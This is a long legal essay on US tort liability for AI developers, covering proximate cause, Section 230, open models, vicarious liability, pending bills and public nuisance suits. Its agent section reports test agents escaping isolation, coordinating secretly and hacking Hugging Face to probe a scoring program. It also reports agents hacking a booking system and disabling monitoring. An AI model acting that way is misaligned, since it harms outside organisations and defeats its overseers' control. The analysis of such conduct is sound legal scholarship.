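Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) gives courts a test that is more helpful to plaintiffs. When an independent act also caused the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. If releasing the model was careless because a novice might use it for a biological attack, the developer can be liable for such an attack even though the attacker was a criminal. The developer would have a better defence if it had carelessly released a model that gave bad medical advice, and a murderer had used that model to translate a map.

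Under this approach, a plaintiff who has proved that misuse of this kind was foreseeable and that the developer guarded against it badly has little left to prove on proximate cause. The fertiliser cases remain a danger for plaintiffs because judges in many states still use older tests, and a judge who dislikes the idea of vast damages can use any step of the analysis to dismiss the case.

### Guns and social media

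Developers will also cite cases that gun makers and social media companies have won. Several of those cases depended on statutes that don't protect AI developers.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005, bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their products. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, families sued the companies that made and sold the rifle he used. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's highest court rejected most of their claims but let them pursue the claim that the companies had unlawfully marketed the rifle for offensive, military-style use. The court allowed it under the Act's exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Remington, the manufacturer, went bankrupt, and its insurers settled in 2022 for $73 million.

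In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the same Act barred Mexico's suit over guns that traffickers had carried to its drug cartels. Mexico relied on the same exception, arguing that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by American dealers. The Court found that Mexico had alleged only indifference to those sales, while aiding and abetting requires deliberate participation.

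No equivalent Act protects AI developers. A family could sue one for negligence without having to find an exception or prove that the company broke a marketing law. Some legislators have proposed safe harbours for developers.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim without relying on any immunity. The law required knowing and substantial assistance, and the Court held that offering the group the same services as everyone else and failing to remove it did not meet that standard.

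This is a serious obstacle to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' separate claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, but not a direct obstacle to negligence, which doesn't require knowing that the user is a killer. Judges could still apply the Court's concern about making a communications company responsible for all its users' crimes. Plaintiffs would reply that a company whose model writes an attacker a tailored answer does more than host his account.

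### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, has protected internet companies from many suits over what their users post. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as its provider.

On a plain reading, Section 230 doesn't protect a model's own output, because the developer's system composes the answer even when a user asks the question. Developers can respond that models learn from text that other people wrote. That argument has some force when a model quotes a web page, but it is weak when the model combines information into advice that no one had written before. At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated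 content would fall outside the protection, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

OpenAI has raised Section 230 among its defences to the suit by Adam Raine's family in San Francisco, so California's state courts may be among the first to rule on whether it covers chatbots. A California judge has already narrowed it for social media companies. In her view, it does not apply to claims about a platform's design unless the plaintiffs seek to hold the company liable for allowing content to exist (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*). Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot's design would have a stronger position still, because the chatbot also wrote the content.

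In the shooting cases, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as speech. Character Technologies made the same argument in *Garcia*, but the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, which criticises her analysis as cursory. She left the question open, and no appeals court considered it before the case settled.

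Even if a model's output is speech, the First Amendment may not always protect it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. No frontier developer would concede that, so *Rice* doesn't establish that a suit could proceed if the developer was only negligent.

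### Closed and open models

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for signs of an attack, refuse requests and close accounts. These powers can prevent killings and also create evidence. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that the company flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day (reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A judge later ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

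Giving a dangerous tool back to someone the company has already flagged resembles negligent entrustment, an established tort claim. Florida's highest court, for example, held in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot someone. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can cover carelessly entrusting someone with a dangerous AI model, even if the model has no defect. This would matter if courts accepted OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

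A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot close the account or report the conversations of someone who runs the model on their own computer, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used a model this way, the families could have challenged only the decision to publish the weights. They would have had to show that a reasonable developer, knowing that people strip safeguards from open models, would have tested for this danger and then withheld the weights or released them in stages.

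A jury would weigh that danger against how much publishing the model benefits researchers, small companies and people defending their own systems. The developer should usually win if the model adds little to what is already available. If the model gives novices substantial help with a biological attack, the developer's inability to withdraw it is a strong reason to find the release careless. Once a capable open model is available, any later attacker could have used it, which raises q and makes causation harder to prove against every other developer, including closed ones.

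### Should only applications be liable?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2024 that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He warned that if manufacturers were liable for every harmful use of their motors, they would stop making them or make them too small to be useful.

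Ramakrishnan rejects this division, since he would apply negligence to the model itself. He argues that negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer, which stricter rules may suppress. His position answers much of Ng's example, because a company that sells ordinary motors isn't careless when a stranger uses one to build a bomb, so it would owe nothing under negligence. Ng's warning applies better to strict liability for misuse.

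Ng's distinction would not protect OpenAI in the shooting cases, because ChatGPT is an application. It would mainly protect developers whose models reach attackers through other companies or as published weights. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it in someone else's cloud and harms another company. In that case, the victim can at least identify and find the business. But when an attacker downloads the weights and builds his own tool, he is the only maker of the application. If he is dead, missing or penniless, a rule that holds only application makers liable would leave the victims with nobody to recover damages from.

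Ng is right that a model's developer can't anticipate every use, and a company choosing safeguards for a hospital chatbot often knows more about that setting than the developer does. But some dangerous abilities are present in a model before anyone builds an application with it, and the developer may be the only party that has tested for them. In the biological case, the developer knew from its own tests what the model could help a novice do, and it alone decided whether to release the model.

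## Who pays when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

An AI agent is a model that receives a goal and carries out the steps itself, for example by browsing the web, running code or logging in to accounts. In the shootings and the hospital attack, a person meant to do harm, but in several incidents in 2026, agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The developer of such an agent cannot blame a criminal, but it can say that it never wanted or expected what the agent did. Courts have no settled way to treat a wrong that no person chose to commit.

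### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It tried to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

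The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that OpenAI considers this the most severe activity of its kind by OpenAI models so far. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, and explained the attack as "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

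In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

Dickinson Wright lists other cases. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later attributed it to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and OpenAI says it is investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information. In a smaller Australian case, a customer asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and Axios reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped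 someone else.

More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. Axios sees this as a sign that they may investigate the breach under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The request contains no accusation, but it makes it riskier for OpenAI to discard records that a plaintiff might later need. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the breach on 30 September. It ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

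### Is the agent a defective product?

If Hugging Face sued under products liability, it would have to show that the model was defective. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than its users would expect, which can defeat a bystander's claim. Ramakrishnan notes that the victims in *Gaines-Tabb*, the Oklahoma City bombing case, lost their defect claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the families in the hospital case could use in California, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

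The risk-utility test works well when the plaintiff can point to a choice the developer made, such as standing instructions that tell a chatbot to please its users. It works less well for a fault that emerged in training, because developers find a model's weights by automated trial and error and don't design them in the usual sense. Hugging Face's main complaint would be that OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents badly, which has little to do with the model's design.

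A weak design defect claim can also damage a good negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors who found no defect in a car's design could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) held that a chatbot is one, and a Missouri appeals court held the same for a ride-hailing app in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025). In 2023, a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms are products. A California state judge held that year that the platforms are not products, but she let the negligence claims against them continue. According to Axios, new European Union rules will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software from December 2026.

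Even if every American court followed *Garcia*, Hugging Face would probably lose on this route, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the research model it mainly blames. Some of the other agents may have run on models OpenAI sells, but OpenAI was using its own copies in the test.

Courts have extended product liability to companies that lease goods or lend them out for business reasons. Ramakrishnan thinks that extending it to internal use would be much more aggressive and could have bad side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects, so if courts stopped requiring a commercial motive, a hobbyist who built a free application on a defective open model could have to pay along with the model's developer.

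In the fitness-class case, by contrast, the customer who lost his place could argue that the agent was a defective product, assuming its user got it from a company that offers it to the public. But he lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### Treating a model like an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. Some scholars, including Anat Lior of Drexel University, would apply this rule to AI, so that developers and users would pay when an agent did something that would be a tort if a person had done it.

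The Hugging Face breach is close to the strongest case for this idea. OpenAI owned the agents, set their task and ran them for its own research. Breaking into a company's systems also resembles an intentional wrong, and Ramakrishnan accepts that an agent pursuing a goal can have an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious.

The two companies would then argue about the scope of employment. An employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. OpenAI could say that spying on the scoring program defeated the purpose of the test. Hugging Face could reply that the agents were doing the assigned task by forbidden means, like a delivery driver who speeds to finish his round. Hugging Face seems to have the better argument, because OpenAI itself explained that the models were trying to solve hard tasks.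 But a court would first have to decide that software with no legal personality can commit a tort on a company's behalf, which would be a large change in the law.

The comparison with employees is harder to apply to careless mistakes, because a court would need a standard for how a careful model behaves. It could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if nearly all of them use the same model, the model's errors become the standard and it can never fall short. Ramakrishnan sees no sensible comparison group for a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

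He also shows that the rule could reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can limit access to a dangerous hacking capability either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by verifying every user's identity and giving approved users a model that complies. Identity checks might prevent as much misuse or more, but the developer would still have a reason to prefer training, because it would pay only when the model itself behaved carelessly. Once someone has downloaded an open model, the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf, so the developer would owe nothing under this rule, however carelessly it had released the model.

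Vicarious liability has one advantage over negligence in that it can cover harms that negligence law does not. If a shop used an agent to detain shoplifters and the agent locked in an innocent customer, the customer would generally have no negligence claim against a developer that had failed to test the agent, because negligence law generally recognises no duty to avoid imprisoning someone by carelessness. A developer that was vicariously liable for its agent's "torts" would have to pay. Ramakrishnan would rather close this gap by widening the duty of care in negligence, which could also reach a testing firm or a data supplier whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

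### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

Negligence covers harm from internal tests, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make negligence easier to prove by letting jurors infer carelessness from a model's behaviour. The doctrine would apply if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The judge would then have to let the jury decide whether the developer had been careless, and the jury could still find for the developer. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

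The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets jurors infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily doesn't happen without it. For example, Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that without examining the underlying data.

Ramakrishnan concedes that a plaintiff with such striking facts could probably find other evidence of carelessness. But he worries about the cost of finding it, which reduces what victims can get in a settlement and may discourage some from suing at all.

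The inference depends on assuming that careful developers don't have such accidents. A similar assumption seems reasonable for a car at a red light. But nobody yet knows how to train a highly capable agent that never misbehaves, so an agent's attempt to hack is weak evidence that its developer trained it carelessly. The agents' escape from a supposedly isolated test is stronger evidence of carelessness, because engineers have much more experience isolating computers than training safe agents.

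Hugging Face might not need the doctrine. It could show that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised board, and that OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI could hardly call an escape unforeseeable, since it had tried to isolate the agents. It might answer that it followed the best practice of the time and that nobody expected agents to cooperate on this scale. A jury could accept that, but Hugging Face would still have a good case on breach.

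Causation is much simpler here than in the shooting cases because no human criminal came between OpenAI and the harm, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The operators of RubyGems would have more trouble showing causation because they would first have to prove whose agents attacked them.

Hugging Face is therefore most likely to succeed with a negligence claim, but it might recover little. Unless the agents damaged its data or equipment, the economic-loss rule could bar its claim for the cost of the investigation and any lost business. Ramakrishnan's proposed extension of the duty of care would help, because breaking into a company's servers would be a crime if a person did it. Vicarious liability might also avoid the problem, if a court were willing to adopt it.

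If the same agents had shut down a hospital's network and patients had died, the economic-loss rule would not apply to their families' claims. The families could use the same evidence of carelessness, and OpenAI could not shift part of the blame to a human attacker.

### What legislators have passed and proposed

As Ramakrishnan explains, California's AB 316, which became law in 2025, prevents a defendant in a civil case from arguing that it isn't liable because the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue or set a standard of fault, so victims still need a claim such as negligence. In a California court, OpenAI could not avoid liability by saying that the agents had attacked Hugging Face on their own, but it could still argue that it had been careful.

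The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would go much further and treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. The U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- It failed to take reasonable care in the design, which includes training and testing.
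- It carelessly failed to give adequate warnings or instructions.
- The system did not match an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. This is strict liability, so the developer would pay even if it had taken "all possible care".

One clause of the bill resembles the malfunction doctrine. In a design case, a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not due solely to other causes. The bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which would help victims whose claims the economic-loss rule now bars.

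The bill fits the Hugging Face breach less well than its broad definitions suggest. Its definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use. But its test is whether the design was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", so OpenAI would argue that the bill doesn't cover a model it never distributed. The bill also mentions harm to businesses but names only individuals and attorneys general among those who may sue, so Hugging Face might have to persuade an attorney general to bring the case.

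Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then, and warns that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would make companies spend time and money on safety when they could use them to keep America ahead in AI. That objection is strongest against the strict liability ground, because a company might have to pay even if it took extra care.

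Senator Marsha Blackburn put very similar terms into a discussion draft in March 2026. Her draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that by mid-October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

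The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a bill for states to adopt. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Anyone who can already bring a products liability claim in the state could sue under it. Existing tests would still decide whether a model was defective, but courts would also have to consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer had secured it, and how thoroughly and independently the developer had tested it. These factors fit Hugging Face's complaint much better than a search for an alternative design does.

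Under the draft, developers would have to keep records of their tests and of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. This would reduce their incentive to avoid keeping evidence, but not their incentive to avoid looking for danger. The draft also rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously. It does not clearly cover internal use, because it relies on state products liability law, which usually requires a sale or distribution. But it also makes "deployers" liable, and defines them to include companies that use a model themselves, which would give Hugging Face an argument that internal use is covered.

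Tsalidis would also stop developers from using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can't bind outsiders like Hugging Face, which never agreed to it, but it can leave a small customer paying for a fault that only the developer could have fixed. The AI LEAD Act would also make unreasonable terms of this kind unenforceable.

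Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft concerns harm that AI agents cause and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It seems to cover victims like Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test.

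Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. MeriTalk adds that federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offending companies.

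MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley argued at the Senate hearing for the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". That sounds like strict liability, but liability under his bill with Murphy depends on what a developer knew and which safeguards it used. The bill's prospects are doubtful. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

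The bill would fit the Hugging Face breach better than the AI LEAD Act would, because the bill's conditions for developers do not mention a sale. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny having reason to know that they could hack. A civil case would then depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, which a jury would have to decide in an ordinary negligence suit anyway.

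## Can governments sue AI developers for public nuisance?

While Congress debated those bills, California turned to public nuisance, a much older kind of claim. On 16 November 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting the public's safety at risk, and he isn't trying to recover Hugging Face's losses. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the agents' cyberattacks.

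### What makes a nuisance public

Section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Blocking a road is a traditional example. An interference can be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or because a law forbids the conduct. It can also be unreasonable if the conduct is continuing or has lasting effects and the defendant knows or should know that it significantly affects the public right.

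The Restatement's commentary adds a limit that matters for AI. The right not to be assaulted or carelessly injured is an individual right, and it does not become a public right even if many people are injured separately.

States, cities and other public bodies usually bring public nuisance claims. A private person can claim damages only for a different kind of harm from the one the public suffers. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, explains an individual's federal suit that includes public nuisance among its four claims. This rule would be an obstacle for that plaintiff.

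The usual remedy is abatement, an order to stop the nuisance or pay for removing it. Because abatement prevents future harm rather than compensating for past harm, as damages do, a judge can order it before a disaster. It could therefore avoid part of the judgment-proof problem, since a judge, like a regulator, could order precautions even from a developer with few assets.

The claim also suits harm spread over many people. If models help criminals commit thousands of break-ins across a state, few victims could connect their loss to a particular developer, as a negligence suit requires. A state suing for nuisance can instead try to prove that the developer substantially contributed to the danger as a whole.

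### From cigarettes to social media

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers, and other states followed, many of them pleading public nuisance. Four states settled separately, and in 1998 the other 46 settled for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. The companies settled before any appeals court had approved the nuisance theory, and a federal judge in Texas had already dismissed one such claim. The states could spend the money as they liked, and most of it did not go towards reducing smoking.

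Governments won a clearer victory in *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeals court held ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams responsible for lead paint in homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The counties and cities that sued didn't have to prove which company's paint was in which home. The trial judge had ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. Any money left after four years would return to the companies, which distinguished the payment from damages. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, reducing the sum to about $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

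Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar case in 2008. It held that the paint makers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children, and that the state had not shown interference with a public right.

The opioid cases produced even larger settlements, now worth more than $50 billion in total. In one of them, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, most of which state and local governments must spend on dealing with the epidemic. But the companies have often won when they fought on:

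- In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of one year of treatment and prevention. The state's Supreme Court reversed the order in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, and noted that the company had no control over its drugs after selling them.
- In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's products liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even claims that sought only abatement. This removed the legal basis for an order that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart pay two counties about $650 million.

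A federal appeals court took a broader view of West Virginia's law in 2025, when it revived a suit against opioid distributors.

Hundreds of school districts now argue that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube created a nuisance by making their platforms addictive to children. In 2024 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing those cases, let most of the nuisance claims proceed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken a consumer-protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state's nuisance claim in the same suit was left for a judge.

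Based on this record, AI developers have good reason to fear a nuisance suit but also a fair chance of defeating one. Most of the money from past nuisance suits has come from settlements, which companies paid partly to escape thousands of other cases.

### The suits against AI developers

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging wrongful death, mental distress and "dangerous public nuisance". Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier used the last phrase in a complaint he filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accuses them of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing and of hiding its dangers, especially to children. Florida wants the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in the state is itself a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

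In September Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that would reach well beyond ChatGPT's effects on children. It would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had endorsed the request, since Altman had publicly supported slowing down. The argument is weak because a company can want every developer to slow down without wanting a court to stop it alone. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

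Eight more states, seven with Republican attorneys general and one with a Democrat, sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they allege a nuisance that endangers residents' health. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values.

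Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, alleging at least $2.035 billion in injury from negligence and nuisance. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) relays a local report that the state based this figure on the number of Oregon children who use or have access to ChatGPT. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how many of them ChatGPT has harmed.

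California's suit is the most relevant to catastrophic harm. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state fears attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. It also reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

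California also accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties for the two defendants named so far would total $400,000. A court might count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models could still matter more than the penalties.

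Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from building more advanced models. They sued under the unfair competition law, arguing that the companies' practices create a public nuisance. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

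No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer has created a public nuisance.

### Can a risk be a nuisance?

Suppose a developer releases a model that can help a novice carry out a biological attack, raising the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 2,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That adds 18 expected deaths a year (0.009 × 2,000), but no attack has happened yet. Negligence law offers no compensation because there is no injury. A state could still ask a judge to treat the danger itself as a public nuisance.

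Older law gives the state some support. The Restatement's examples of interference with public safety include storing explosives in the middle of a city, which is a nuisance even if they never go off. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste site and remove the waste before the explosion or leak that residents feared had occurred. The majority found that a substantial injury was "highly probable". A 1% yearly chance would not meet that standard. But Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that judges should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach makes more sense for catastrophes, because courts should act before mass death becomes probable.

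The same court was much less receptive in *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), a nuisance suit against gun makers, distributors and dealers. It doubted that the public has a right to be free from the threat that some people will misuse a lawful product. A developer would rely on that reasoning and add that nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack the way engineers can study the ground under a waste site. The state's best evidence would be the developer's own tests, if they showed that the model gave novices substantial help. General warnings from executives are weaker evidence. The nonprofits' suit cites the companies' alarming statements about AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at 1 in 4. But a judge couldn't use an estimate like that to determine how much danger one model adds, because it covers the whole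 industry over many years.

California has an easier case because it can point to intrusions that happened. It must still show that they interfered with a right Californians share, and the feared attacks on power grids and hospitals have not happened. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe testing*, which is a sensible comparison. OpenAI can't rebut this argument just by listing the benefits of AI. It would have to show that testing with better isolation and monitoring would have cost too much or produced too little information.

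### Who controls the danger, and what could a judge order?

Courts that require control would treat closed and open models very differently. A developer keeps control of a closed model, and OpenAI had even more control over the agents in its own tests. The agents' escape doesn't help OpenAI much, since the state's complaint is about how OpenAI built and supervised the tests. Under the Rhode Island approach, a developer that publishes a model's weights could defeat the claim by giving up control, and would then benefit from having made the danger permanent. California's rule is better here. Under *ConAgra*, the question is whether the defendant helped to create the nuisance, so publishing the weights could be enough if the developer knew of the danger. When a criminal misuses the model, the state would also face the causation dispute from the shooting cases.

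For a closed model, a judge could order the developer to verify users' identities, or to withhold a dangerous ability until outside experts had tried and failed to get past its filter. California wants OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). An order that required only monitoring might achieve little, because OpenAI has reported that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The judge would need experts to attack the safeguards repeatedly and report back, probably for years.

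For an open model, the closest equivalent to repairing homes would be paying to protect likely targets. If the model was good at finding flaws in hospital software, the developer could fund repairs. A biological danger would be harder to abate, because defences such as vaccines and screening of DNA orders might cost more than the developer has.

An order against one company would also do little if its rivals offered equally dangerous models. The nonprofits avoid this problem by suing five developers at once, but a California court would struggle to control developers abroad. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to ban any system more capable than each company's best current model. That would block safer designs as well as more dangerous ones, and a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means.

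### Should judges do this at all?

Florida has asked a state judge in rural Highlands County to decide whether one of the world's largest AI companies may develop new models. Critics of nuisance suits argue that regulators should make such decisions. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected federal nuisance claims over carbon emissions because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency authority to regulate them. The Court thought the agency was better equipped than judges to set limits. The states can reply that no federal agency has comparable power over frontier AI. California's SB 53 regulates developers, but it does not authorise a company to test dangerous agents carelessly.

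This reply justifies a narrow order better than a broad one. Judges often order defendants to fix a specific unsafe practice, and they can change the order as the facts change. They have no comparable experience deciding whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values, and AI researchers have no agreed test for it.

Critics also complain that the doctrine has no limit. A federal appeals court warned in 1993, in a case about asbestos in schools, that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". If raising the risk of crime were enough, a state could sue the makers of search engines, encryption software or fast cars. *ConAgra* partly limits the doctrine, since the companies had to know of the hazard and promote the dangerous use anyway. For AI, a court could require proof that the developer knew its model significantly increased a grave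 danger and went ahead without safeguards that a reasonable developer would have used. This would exclude most ordinary software, but it would also make the claim much more like negligence.

The courts in Oklahoma and Ohio were also protecting products liability law, which requires a defect and an injury. If a state could avoid both requirements by calling a product a nuisance, manufacturers would lose the limits those requirements place on their liability. This objection is strong against Florida's claim that distributing ChatGPT is a nuisance, but much weaker against California's claim about testing. Products liability probably wouldn't cover the internal research model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face attack, so a nuisance claim would displace little of that law.

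## Should frontier AI development carry strict liability?

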